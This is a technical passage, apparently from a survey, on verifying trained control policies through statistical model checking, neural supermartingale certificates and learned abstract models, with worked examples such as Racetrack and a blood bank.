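Reducing the chance of a wrong result from one in 20 to one in a million takes about four times as many runs, but making the margin of error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or the length of a run, though longer runs take more time. If each run has 100 decisions and the network needs a millisecond for each, 18,445 runs take about half an hour on one processor, and the runs can be split across several processors.

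An error of 0.01 is too large for estimating the probability of much rarer failures, so developers hope to see no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This falls to 5% when p is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p after n runs without a failure. To claim at most one failure per million runs with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If one of 3 million runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per million and the runs no longer support the claim.

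Exact calculation has a large advantage when the probability is very small. Showing by simulation that a blood-bank policy's stockout probability is as low as the minimum of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take nearly 10 billion runs without a stockout.

### Sound and unsound intervals

The width of Hoeffding's interval doesn't depend on how many runs fail, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval uses the observed count. If 29 of 1,000 runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.04, and Hoeffding's from 0 to 0.07. The upper Clopper-Pearson limit is the failure probability at which 29 or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the one at which 29 or more would. Even in the worst case, when half the runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs only 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01.

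Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which treats the estimate as normally distributed. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval contains only 0, which implies that failure is impossible. With a true failure probability of one in 1,000, no failure occurs in 37% of samples of 1,000 runs, so the "95%" interval misses the true value at least 37% of the time.

Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if the probability that its interval contains the true value is at least the confidence level, whatever the true value is. They surveyed the default methods of the available tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this use a sound method for probabilities, and three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the error, only two of ten tools use a sound method. PRISM's simulator uses an unsound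 method in both cases.

Most of the second group go wrong by simulating until the interval is narrow enough. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee if the program recalculates it after every run and stops at the first narrow one, because a lucky series of clean runs narrows the interval and ends the simulation before failures appear. Budde and colleagues measured the effect on 44 queries about average rewards, repeating each calculation 5,000 times. With this kind of stopping rule, a textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 72% of the time on the worst query. Hoeffding's bound always met the required coverage, but it exceeded a ten-minute time limit on 39 of the 44 queries. The problem is easier to avoid for probabilities, because the program can calculate the number of runs in advance, or use part of the permitted error on a rough estimate and calculate the remaining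 runs from that.

If the only question is whether a policy meets a limit, the sequential probability ratio test can stop early without losing its guarantee. Suppose the blood bank must run out of stock within 200 steps with probability at most 0.05. The user picks a value on either side, say 0.04 and 0.06, and the program tracks how many times more likely the runs so far are under the first value than under the second. This ratio starts at 1. Each run without a stockout multiplies it by 0.96/0.94, and each stockout multiplies it by 0.04/0.06. If the user allows a 5% chance of error in each direction, the program accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. For the trained policy, whose true probability is 0.029, this takes about 340 runs on average. The test returns only a verdict, not an estimate of the probability, and the 5% limit on errors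 does not apply if the true probability lies between 0.04 and 0.06.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to bound the whole distribution of an outcome. It needs as many runs as Hoeffding's bound, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate every point of the cumulative distribution to within 0.01. If the outcome is the step at which the blood bank first runs out, one set of runs gives the stockout probability for every horizon up to the length of the runs. If the outcome is the number of units short, the same runs can be used to estimate the shortage that 95% of runs stay below and to bound the average shortage in the worst 5%.

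### Rare failures

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes about 384 million ordinary runs. Two techniques can greatly reduce that number.

Importance sampling simulates a changed model in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. In the four-state example with a0, the only failing run goes from state 0 to state 1 and then to failure, with probability 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14. Suppose the simulator raises the second probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Runs now fail with probability 0.56, but the estimate gives each failing run a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the average is still 0.56 · 0.25 = 0.14. The weighted results vary less from run to run, so the estimate needs about an eighth as many runs for the same precision. Calculating the weights requires knowing the model's transition probabilities.

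A badly chosen change to the model can leave some failures out of the sample. The policy that picks a1 20% of the time fails directly from state 0 with probability 0.12 and through state 1 with probability 0.128. If the changed model made the direct failure a one-in-10,000 event, each one would count 1,200 times, but nine out of ten samples of 1,000 runs would contain none. Those samples would give an estimate of about 0.128 instead of 0.248, with no sign of the error.

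Importance splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure without changing the model's transition probabilities. The user defines levels of increasing danger. The program saves the states in which runs reach the first level, starts many new runs from them, and does the same at each later level. If one run in 100 reaches the first level, one in 100 of the restarted runs reaches the second, and one in 100 of those restarted from there fails, the failure probability is one in a million. In this example, roughly 350,000 partial runs can match the precision of 384 million complete ones, provided that the states saved at each level are about equally likely to lead to failure. The simulator only needs to be able to save and restore states.

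The levels have to follow the way failures develop. Stock is a poor basis for the blood bank's levels because about half of its stockouts happen without the stock first dropping below five units. A level at five units would give these runs no intermediate point from which to restart.

Both techniques also complicate the statistics. The weights in importance sampling can be larger than 1, so the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply. Budde and colleagues list sound intervals for rare-event simulation as future work.

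### Maps of the Racetrack

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to trained networks. Its test case was Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car has to get from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can change the car's speed along each axis by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The track is slippery, so the change fails with probability 0.2 and the car keeps its old speed.

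The networks have two hidden layers of 64 units and receive the car's position, its speed and its distances from the walls and the goal. Gros and his co-authors trained them with deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for a crash. With larger penalties the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones it learned to crash quickly.

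When a network picks an action that the model does not allow, the run enters a "stalled" state, so these mistakes stay visible. COOL-MC instead replaces the action with another.

The team estimated the probability of crashing or reaching the goal from every cell of the track, with the car starting at rest, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and mapped the results in colour. On the smallest track, the best network crashed with probability below 0.1 from most cells. On the two larger tracks, the crash probability was above 0.5 over substantial areas. In a stress test with the probability of action failure raised to 0.5, they compared the network with the best possible policy, calculated with an exact model checker. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line, which means that much of the risk came from the network rather than the slippery track.

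The maps also showed training problems that were not visible in the average reward. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in one area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, one network always began its training runs at the start line. It happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part. Starting the training runs from random cells avoided this.

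The team later enlarged one track until its MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, and the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the policy. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always succeeded needed few runs, while half-trained ones needed many, because results vary most when the two outcomes are about equally likely. Covering whole maps still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 processor hours.

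The tool modes must have used an adaptive method, since the number of runs depended on the results. Its default was probably Chen's method, which, according to Budde and colleagues, appears sound in practice but has no complete proof. Newer versions of modes use the Clopper-Pearson interval by default.

Comparing a trained policy with the best possible one requires the whole MDP, so it is not feasible for the largest models. D'Argenio and colleagues instead simulate many randomly generated policies. A 32-bit number represents each policy, and a hash function combines this number with the current state to select an action. The best policy found shows what is achievable, but the sample may have missed a better one.

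### Training and checking on one model

MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, trains the policy on the formal model, so there is no separate simulator that could behave differently. The user supplies a model in JANI, a format shared by several model checkers, along with a goal to reach and states to avoid. MoGym turns the model into a training environment with the usual programming interface. According to MoGym's published artifact, the network resolves the open choices of one component of the model. After training, the statistical model checker modes checks the network on the same model. Any error in the model affects both training and checking, so the check cannot reveal it.

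Developers can also use the results during training. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, pause training at intervals, check the network from many states and focus further training on the states where it does badly. On Racetrack, this made performance more even across the map and raised the probability of reaching the goal. A successor method, RARE, also restores saved states to guide exploration, but Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis, notes that researchers had demonstrated it only in discrete settings.

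In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) train a network to imitate a slow planning program on Frozen Lake and Pac-Man. The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to performance, so they use statistical model checking to estimate the reward the network earns, and collect more training examples where the network does worse than the planner.

### What the confidence level means

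A 95% confidence level means that if we repeated the whole simulation many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the policy's true failure probability. That probability is a fixed number, so any one interval either contains it or does not. The probability that this particular policy is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

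Suppose a team tests 1,000 policies, of which only 10 meet the requirement. A test with 95% confidence can wrongly pass up to 5% of the others, or about 50 policies. About five out of six passing policies would then violate the requirement, even though the team ran every test correctly.

The confidence level also applies to only one interval at a time. The larger of the original Racetrack maps has 990 cells, including walls, so at 95% confidence per cell as many as 50 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. To have 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, the program can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells. Hoeffding's bound then requires about 53,000 runs per cell instead of 18,445.

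D'Argenio and colleagues use the same correction when they compare many policies. Without it, the policy with the best estimate is likely to be one whose runs happened to go well, and its confidence interval will be too favourable more often than the stated confidence level allows. A developer who checks a network after every stage of training and keeps the best version has the same problem. The simplest solution is to choose the version first and then estimate its failure probability from new runs.

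## Supermartingale certificates: proving a bound without a finite model

A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the function meets a few conditions, each concerning at most one step of the system, the policy reaches its goal safely with at least a stated probability. This bound holds with certainty, unlike one from simulation, and it covers an unlimited horizon. Interval MDPs need a finite model, and the model's errors accumulate over a run, but a certificate needs no such model.

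### The four conditions

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the version that fits the requirement "reach the goal without entering an unsafe state first". Let p be the required probability, which must be below 1. A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale if

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state;
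- V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state;
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
- there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the goal where V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average of V after one step is at most V(s) − ε.

If p is 0.9, V must be at least 10 in every unsafe state. In a run that fails, V therefore has to rise from 1 or less to at least 10, although it falls on average at every step.

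In the four-state example, a requirement of p = 0.857 means that V must be at least 1/0.143 = 6.993 in the failure state. With ε = 0.01, the values below meet all four conditions for the policy that picks a0.

| State | V | Average of V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 · 1.414 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.990 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 7.02 = 1.404 |
| Goal | 0 | no condition |
| Failure | 7.02 | no condition |

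The values in the table prove that the policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.857. The true probability is 0.86, and the small gap comes from ε. Each value is 7.02 times the state's failure probability plus 0.01 times the expected number of steps left, so state 0 gets 7.02 · 0.14 + 0.01 · 1.7 ≈ 1. With ε = 0.001, the same method proves a bound of 0.8597. No reach-avoid supermartingale can prove a bound of exactly 0.86, because ε has to be positive. For the policy that picks a1, none can prove a bound of 0.32 or more.

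The recipe is useless in practice, because it needs the failure probability that the certificate is supposed to bound. But the numbers can come from anywhere, even a guess, because anyone can check them one state at a time without solving any equations.

### Why the conditions prove the bound

The values of V along a run form a supermartingale if they are fixed at 0 once the run enters the goal and at 1/(1 − p) once it reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). A supermartingale is a random process whose average next value is never above its current value.

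This limits how many runs can climb. The average over all runs is at most 1 at the start and never rises. If a share q of the runs reached 1/(1 − p), those runs alone would contribute q/(1 − p) to the average, so q/(1 − p) cannot exceed 1 and q is at most 1 − p. The general form of this argument is the supermartingale inequality, which holds for any non-negative supermartingale X and any λ > 0:

P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀] / λ,

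where E[X₀] is the average starting value. In the example, at most 1/7.02 = 14.2% of runs can reach the failure state.

V has to fall by a fixed amount so that the remaining runs reach the goal instead of wandering forever. Each step before a run stops lowers the average value of V by at least ε. The total fall cannot exceed the starting value, so the expected number of steps before a run stops is at most 1/ε, and a run that never stops has probability 0. Žikelić and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a theorem on the convergence of supermartingales. With ε = 0, a robot that never moves would pass, because V would stay constant along its runs.

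Together, the two arguments show that, with probability at least p, the run reaches the goal before V reaches 1/(1 − p), and so before the run enters an unsafe state. The arguments fail for p = 1, where 1/(1 − p) is undefined, so the method can prove that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1 only if there is no unsafe region.

### Training a network as the certificate

Earlier methods searched for certificates among polynomials, which restricted them to systems with polynomial dynamics. Žikelić and colleagues let V be a neural network. Their program alternates between a learner, which proposes a network, and a verifier, which tries to prove that the network meets the conditions:

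1. PPO trains a policy with a reward of 1 in the goal region and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. The learner trains V on sample states. The training penalises V wherever it breaks a condition, and it approximates the average of V after one step by drawing noise samples. The last layer of V can only output positive numbers, so the first condition holds automatically.
3. The verifier checks the other three conditions for every state in the region of interest. If they all hold, the program returns the policy and the proven probability.
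4. Otherwise, the verifier gives the learner the states where a condition failed as new training examples and makes its grid finer. The program then returns to step 2. When time runs out, it returns "Unknown".

For the starting and unsafe regions, the verifier divides the space into cells and bounds V over each cell by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. The fourth condition is harder to check because it involves the policy, the dynamics and the noise as well as V. The verifier tests it only at grid points, with a safety margin that covers the states in between.

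The margin depends on Lipschitz constants. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times the change in its input. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and suppose that every state lies within distance τ of a grid point. At a state near the grid point, V is lower by at most L_V · τ. The policy's action differs by at most L_π · τ, so the next state differs by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and its value by at most L_V times that. Adding these errors gives the stricter condition

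average of V after one step < V(x) − τ · K, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If a grid point x passes this test, every state within distance τ of it meets the original condition.

The verifier also needs an upper bound on the average of V over the noise. It divides the noise into cells, finds the highest value V could have for each cell, and averages these values, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The proof therefore doesn't use the training samples, so poor samples can waste time but can't produce a false certificate.

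The grid can become very large. If L_f and L_π are 1 and L_V is 10, then K is 30, and a τ of 0.001 requires V to fall by at least 0.03 at each grid point. With that τ, covering a square of side 2 takes 4 million points, and covering a four-dimensional cube of the same side takes 256 trillion.

The method also needs a policy whose action changes gradually with the state, such as a network that outputs a force. A policy that jumps between separate actions, like the aircraft networks, has no Lipschitz constant.

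### What the first experiments proved

Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks: a simple system with two state variables, a pendulum with added noise, and an agent that must pass two obstacles. The policy and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units. They ran the program for up to three hours at several thresholds and recorded the highest one it could prove. For comparison, they took an older kind of certificate, which proves only that a run reaches the goal, and then worked out what it implied about safety.

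| Task | Older certificate | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

These bounds have no time limit, whereas Bacci and Parker's bounds for a pendulum covered six or seven steps. The pendulums and policies differ, so the comparison shows only what kind of guarantee each method gives.

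A second experiment is closer to checking how safe an already trained policy is. Žikelić and colleagues trained the policies with only 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100, then kept each policy fixed and trained only the certificate. The program failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved bounds of 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

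The guarantees therefore apply to the repaired policies, not to the ones that PPO produced. The bounds also depend on how well the search went. For the two-variable system, starting from the policy with less training led to a higher bound (96.7%) than starting from the one with more (93.3%).

### Thresholds close to certainty

A failure probability of 10% is far too high for most safety-critical uses, but higher thresholds are much harder to prove this way. V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. If the shortest distance between the two regions is d, V's Lipschitz constant must be at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d. For p = 0.999999 and d = 0.5, that is about 2 million.

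A large constant K requires a fine grid. In a starting state, V is at most 1, so it cannot fall by more than 1, and the margin τ · K must be smaller than 1. If K is 2 million, τ must be below 0.0000005, and a uniform grid over a square of side 2 needs at least 16 trillion points.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. The conditions become a value of at most 0 in the starting states, at least log(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe states, and

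log(average of exp(V) after one step) ≤ V(s) − ε

elsewhere, as long as V(s) is below log(1/(1 − p)). If a function meets these conditions, its exponential is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same proof applies. The table shows the smallest possible Lipschitz constants for d = 0.5.

| Threshold p | Ordinary value in unsafe states | Ordinary constant | Logarithmic value in unsafe states | Logarithmic constant |
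|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 19,998 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,998 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The logarithm also turns the safety margin from a fixed amount into a percentage of the certificate's value. The ordinary check subtracts the same τ · K everywhere, so the steep slope near the unsafe region determines the margin near the starting states too. In the logarithmic check, moving by τ can change exp(V) by at most a factor of e^(τK). With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, the change is at most about 2%.

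Badings and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.9999 and a state where the logarithmic certificate is 5, so the ordinary value is e⁵ ≈ 148.4. The ordinary margin would be 200, which requires the average value after one step to be below −51.6. This is impossible for a non-negative function. The logarithmic check requires the average to be below 145.5. The grid would have to be more than 60 times finer along each axis to make the ordinary check equally lenient.

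They also tightened the Lipschitz estimates. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound, usually the product of one constant per layer. In a small network from the paper, raising the first input by 1 changes two hidden units by 4 and −1, and these units enter the output with weights 1 and 2. The usual bound multiplies the total size of the changes by the largest weight, which gives 5 · 2 = 10. The tighter bound multiplies the size of each change by its own weight and adds the results, which gives 4 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 6.

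The limit can fall further because a standard hidden unit computes the average of its input x and |x|. The movements partly cancel in the x half, leaving 4 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 2, so the final limit is the average of 2 and 6, or 4. This calculation took 0.2 seconds for the networks in the experiments, while a specialised solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better limit.

Badings and colleagues ran each task ten times with a limit of 30 minutes per run and counted a threshold as proven if at least eight runs succeeded. The baseline was their own implementation of the ordinary certificates.

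| Task | State variables | Highest threshold, baseline (average time) | Highest threshold, new method (average time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | below 0.9 | 0.999999 (454 s) |
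| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

With the new method, the threshold no longer has much effect on the running time. On the linear system, the method took 47 seconds for a threshold of 0.8 and 42 seconds for 0.999999. The certificate also covers all starting states, whereas simulation would need about 3 million runs without a failure from each starting state.

Certificates remove the limit on the horizon, but the number of state variables is still a severe limit. On a task with four variables, the method proved a probability bound of 0.9999 in five of ten runs and took up to 90 minutes. Interval methods reached a similar number of variables for neural systems, about four or five.

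The method also assumes that the noise has a known distribution within a bounded range. This assumption matters more when the certified probability is 0.999999 than when it is 0.9, because a disturbance outside that range in one of every 100,000 runs could cause more failures than the certificate allows.

To test whether the starting policy matters, Badings and colleagues trained policies with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, for between 10,000 and a million steps. The program could certify most of them at 0.999999, though it needed different settings for different tasks. Longer training tended to make certification slightly slower, and they suggest this may be because the policies fit the reward too closely. Here too, the learner changes the policy as well as the certificate. A developer who needs a bound for a policy already in use would have to keep that policy fixed, and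 the earlier program failed in this harder case.

### Programs and continuous time

The certificate can be simpler if the only requirement is to avoid failure. If a function is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and never rises on average outside them, then its value in any state is an upper bound on the probability of failing from there. This follows from the supermartingale inequality with λ = 1. In the four-state example, a function with value 0.14 in state 0, 0.2 in state 1, 0 in the goal and 1 in the failure state meets these conditions under a0, and the bound of 0.14 from state 0 is exact. The function doesn't have to fall by a fixed amount on average, because the certificate doesn't need to prove that the policy reaches the goal.

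Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, first published in 2023, train networks as certificates of this kind for probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers as they run. Their learner lowers the bound at sample states, and an SMT solver checks the certificate by searching for any state that breaks a logical formula. The solver needs no Lipschitz constants, so the method can handle programs that branch abruptly, for example when a counter passes a limit. When the learner could use the program's code, the bounds were at least as tight as those from an existing method for linear certificates. The method also worked on programs that the linear method could not handle. However, SMT solvers do not scale to large networks, as Badings and colleagues point out.

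All of these methods assume that time passes in steps, but a physical system moves continuously, and a stepwise model of it behaves differently. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) compares a stepwise system that, apart from noise, halves its distance from zero at each time unit with a continuous one that moves towards zero at a rate of half its current distance. After one time unit, the stepwise system has 50% of its distance left and the continuous one about 61%, so a certificate for the stepwise model proves nothing about the continuous one.

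They therefore replace the average change over one step with the average rate of change at each instant. For a system with one variable that moves with average speed f and noise of strength g, the rate for a certificate V(x) is

f · V′(x) + ½ · g² · V″(x),

where V′ is the slope of V and V″ its curvature. The second term is missing in a system without noise. Suppose V = x², the system moves towards zero with speed equal to x, and g = 1. The rate is −2x² + 1, so V falls on average only where x is more than about 0.71 from zero. Closer in, the noise pushes the system outwards faster than the movement pulls it back. Because the formula contains a slope and a curvature, V has to be a smooth function, so its network cannot use the standard hidden units with their sharp corner at zero.

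Neustroev and colleagues' certificate also covers what happens after the run reaches its goal. A reach-avoid supermartingale places no conditions on V inside the goal region, so a run could enter the goal, leave it and crash. Their certificate uses four levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. V is at most α_RA in the starting states and at least β_RA in the unsafe ones, which proves that the run reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA. Inside the goal, V must keep falling until it is below α_S, and all states where V is at most β_S must belong to the goal. The probability that the run eventually stays in the goal for good is then at least 1 − α_S/β_S. With levels of 1, 10, 20 and 400, the lower bounds are 95% for arriving safely and 90% for staying.

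### Requirements on endless runs

Some requirements concern an entire endless run, such as "return to the charging station again and again" or "eventually settle in the safe zone and stay there". The omega-regular properties are a large class of such requirements that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a language for describing single runs without probabilities. Researchers reduce each property to pairs of regions (A, B) and require that any run visiting A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. For the charging station, A is the set of all states and B is the station.

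Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for the whole class in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*. The function must fall by at least ε on average in states that are in A but not in B, and must not rise on average in states outside both. In B it may rise by any amount. Because the function has a lower bound, the probability that a run keeps visiting A forever after its last visit to B is zero, so the requirement holds with probability 1.

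A policy that succeeds in 95% of runs fails that test, as does one that never succeeds. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended certificates to any required probability. Its algorithms find these certificates automatically when polynomial inequalities can describe both the system and the controller, which excludes most neural policies.

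Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, noticed that reinforcement learning already produces functions that are nearly supermartingale certificates. A policy's value function gives the expected future reward from each state, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Suppose the reward is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere. Outside B, a state's value is γ times the average value of the next state, so the value rises on average by a factor of 1/γ per step. Subtracting the value from its maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a non-negative function that falls on average outside B.

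In the four-state example with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in both the goal and the failure state, the two end states have value 10, state 1 has value 9, and state 0 has value 8.37 under a0. Subtracting each value from 10 gives a function that is 0 in the end states, 1 in state 1 and 1.63 in state 0. Its average after one step from state 0 is 0.7, so the function falls on average, which proves that every run ends in one of the two end states with probability 1.

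The result for general pairs (A, B) has two forms. The first also gives a reward in states from which the run will never visit A or B again, so the user has to work out which states these are under the policy. The second can be built from the requirement alone. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A, but the reward must be large enough compared with the penalty. Both forms assume a fixed limit on the average time the policy takes to reach the states it should reach.

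Abate and co-authors tested both forms on a slippery 20×20 maze with eight requirements, using one policy that meets each requirement with probability 1 and one that does not. All the satisfying policies produced valid certificates and none of the violating ones did. PRISM confirmed the probabilities, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 for the violating policies. The experiment checks the theory more than it demonstrates a new capability, because the maze is finite and PRISM can compute the probabilities without a certificate.

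The method is most promising for large and continuous systems, where a network would have to learn the value function. They leave that for future work, and accuracy could be a problem. If γ is 0.99 and the policy needs up to 100 steps on average, the guaranteed decrease per step can be as small as 0.004, on a function that ranges from 0 to 100. A learned value function with errors larger than that could fail the check even for a perfect policy.

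### When the search finds no certificate

Sometimes a policy meets its requirement but no certificate of a given kind exists. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the example of a casino where each gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. Gamblers in debt can keep borrowing, but the coin is then slightly biased against them. With probability 1, every gambler eventually ends up permanently in debt. But the expected number of rounds before the first debt is infinite, so a certificate that decreases by ε in expectation in every round before then would need an infinite starting value.

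They solve the problem by treating reaching debt and returning from it as separate questions. If a gambler in debt wins 45% of the bets, the chance of ever getting out of debt is at most 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each time a gambler falls into debt, there is at least an 18% chance that it is for good, so the returns must eventually stop. It remains to prove that every solvent gambler reaches debt, and there are already complete certificates for this that do not need a finite expected time.

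For requirements that hold with a probability below 1, their method adds a region that a run may leave, and proves that the requirement holds with at least the probability that the run stays inside forever. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that their certificates are complete when the requirement holds with probability 1, meaning that a certificate always exists. When the probability is lower, there are certificates that prove a bound as close to the true probability as the user wishes. These results cover systems with countably many states, such as programs with unbounded whole numbers, but finding a certificate may still be hard.

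In practice, a failed search usually has a simpler cause, such as too small a network, too coarse a grid or too little time. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), whose *VeRecycle* method reuses certificates after part of a system changes, call the result inconclusive when time runs out. The three policies that Žikelić and colleagues could not certify without changing them may have been unsafe, or safe but hard to certify.

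The verifier's counterexamples are also inconclusive about the policy. They are states where the proposed function violates a condition, which is evidence against the function, but the policy may still behave well there.

As with the upper bounds from cells, evidence against the policy has to come from another source, such as a certificate for the opposite claim. The functions that limit the probability of failure can also limit the probability of success, if the goal takes the place of the failure states. For the policy that picks a1 in the four-state example, the values 1 at the goal, 0.8 in state 1, 0.32 in state 0 and 0 at failure never rise on average. The policy therefore reaches the goal from state 0 with probability at most 0.32 and cannot meet a requirement above that figure.

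## Checking a policy against a learned model

Exact calculation, abstractions and certificates all need a written description of the environment. Developers often have only a simulator whose code is too complex to translate into PRISM, or a physical system they can run but not describe. Statistical model checking works in that situation, but it doesn't produce a model that a developer could inspect or analyse further. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train neural networks to produce a small finite MDP from the policy's runs. A model checker can then check properties of this learned model, and a bound limits how far the results can be from the true values.

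### What the program learns

The program starts with a trained policy and an environment in which it can run that policy. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the code is a string of bits, and each string is one state of the learned model. Training produces four things:

- an encoder φ, which turns a real state s into a code φ(s);
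- a learned MDP, with transition probabilities and rewards for the codes;
- a decoder that turns the model's actions into real ones, which is necessary when real actions are continuous, such as a force;
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original but sees only the code.

For balancing a pole on a cart, the code has nine bits, so the model has 512 states. The program learns six of the bits. The other three are labels that record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole leans too far and whether the episode has ended. The encoder copies these labels from the real state, so a safe state and a failure never share a code.

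The distilled policy can run in the learned model, where it takes the code as input, and in the real environment, where the encoder first converts each state into a code. The original policy cannot run in the learned model because it needs details that the code leaves out. The model checker's results therefore apply to the distilled policy.

### From local errors to a bound

Suppose the distilled policy runs in the real environment for a very long time, starting a new episode whenever one ends. Two averages over the steps of this run measure the quality of the learned model:

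- the reward loss L_R, the average difference between the real reward and the learned one;
- the transition loss L_P, the average total variation distance between the real and the learned distribution over the next code.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a step from a state can only succeed or fail, and the true probability of failure is 0.2 but the model gives 0.15, the distance is 0.05.

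The bound concerns discounted probabilities, in which a run that fails at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. This equals the ordinary probability of failure if every run also had a chance of 1 − γ of being cut short at each step. Let x(s) be the discounted failure probability in the real environment and x̄(φ(s)) the one in the learned model. Delgrange and his co-authors prove that

average of |x(s) − x̄(φ(s))| ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

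Let e be the average error. The error in one state has two sources. The learned model may send runs to the wrong next codes, which adds at most L_P on average. The values of the next states are also wrong by e on average, because in the long run the policy's distribution over states is the same at every step. Both errors are multiplied by γ because they lie one step ahead, so e ≤ γ · (L_P + e), and solving for e gives the bound.

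The corresponding bound for rewards is (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ), where K limits the size of the learned model's values. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −½ and ½, K can be as large as 50.

To see how the bound behaves, suppose the program learns the four-state example correctly for the policy that picks a0, except that it gives state 1 a failure probability of 0.15 instead of 0.2. The model's overall failure probability is then 0.7 · 0.15 = 0.105 instead of 0.14. Each run passes once through state 0 and once through an end state, and 70% of runs also pass through state 1. State 1 accounts for 0.7/2.7, or 26%, of all steps, so L_P is 0.26 · 0.05 = 0.013.

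| γ | True average error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.246 |
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 1.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.026 | 12.9 |

The model is equally good in every row, and its true error hardly changes. The bound grows because it allows for a new error at every step, and a larger γ makes more steps count. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bounds for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 give no information. For undiscounted probabilities, γ is 1 and there is no bound.

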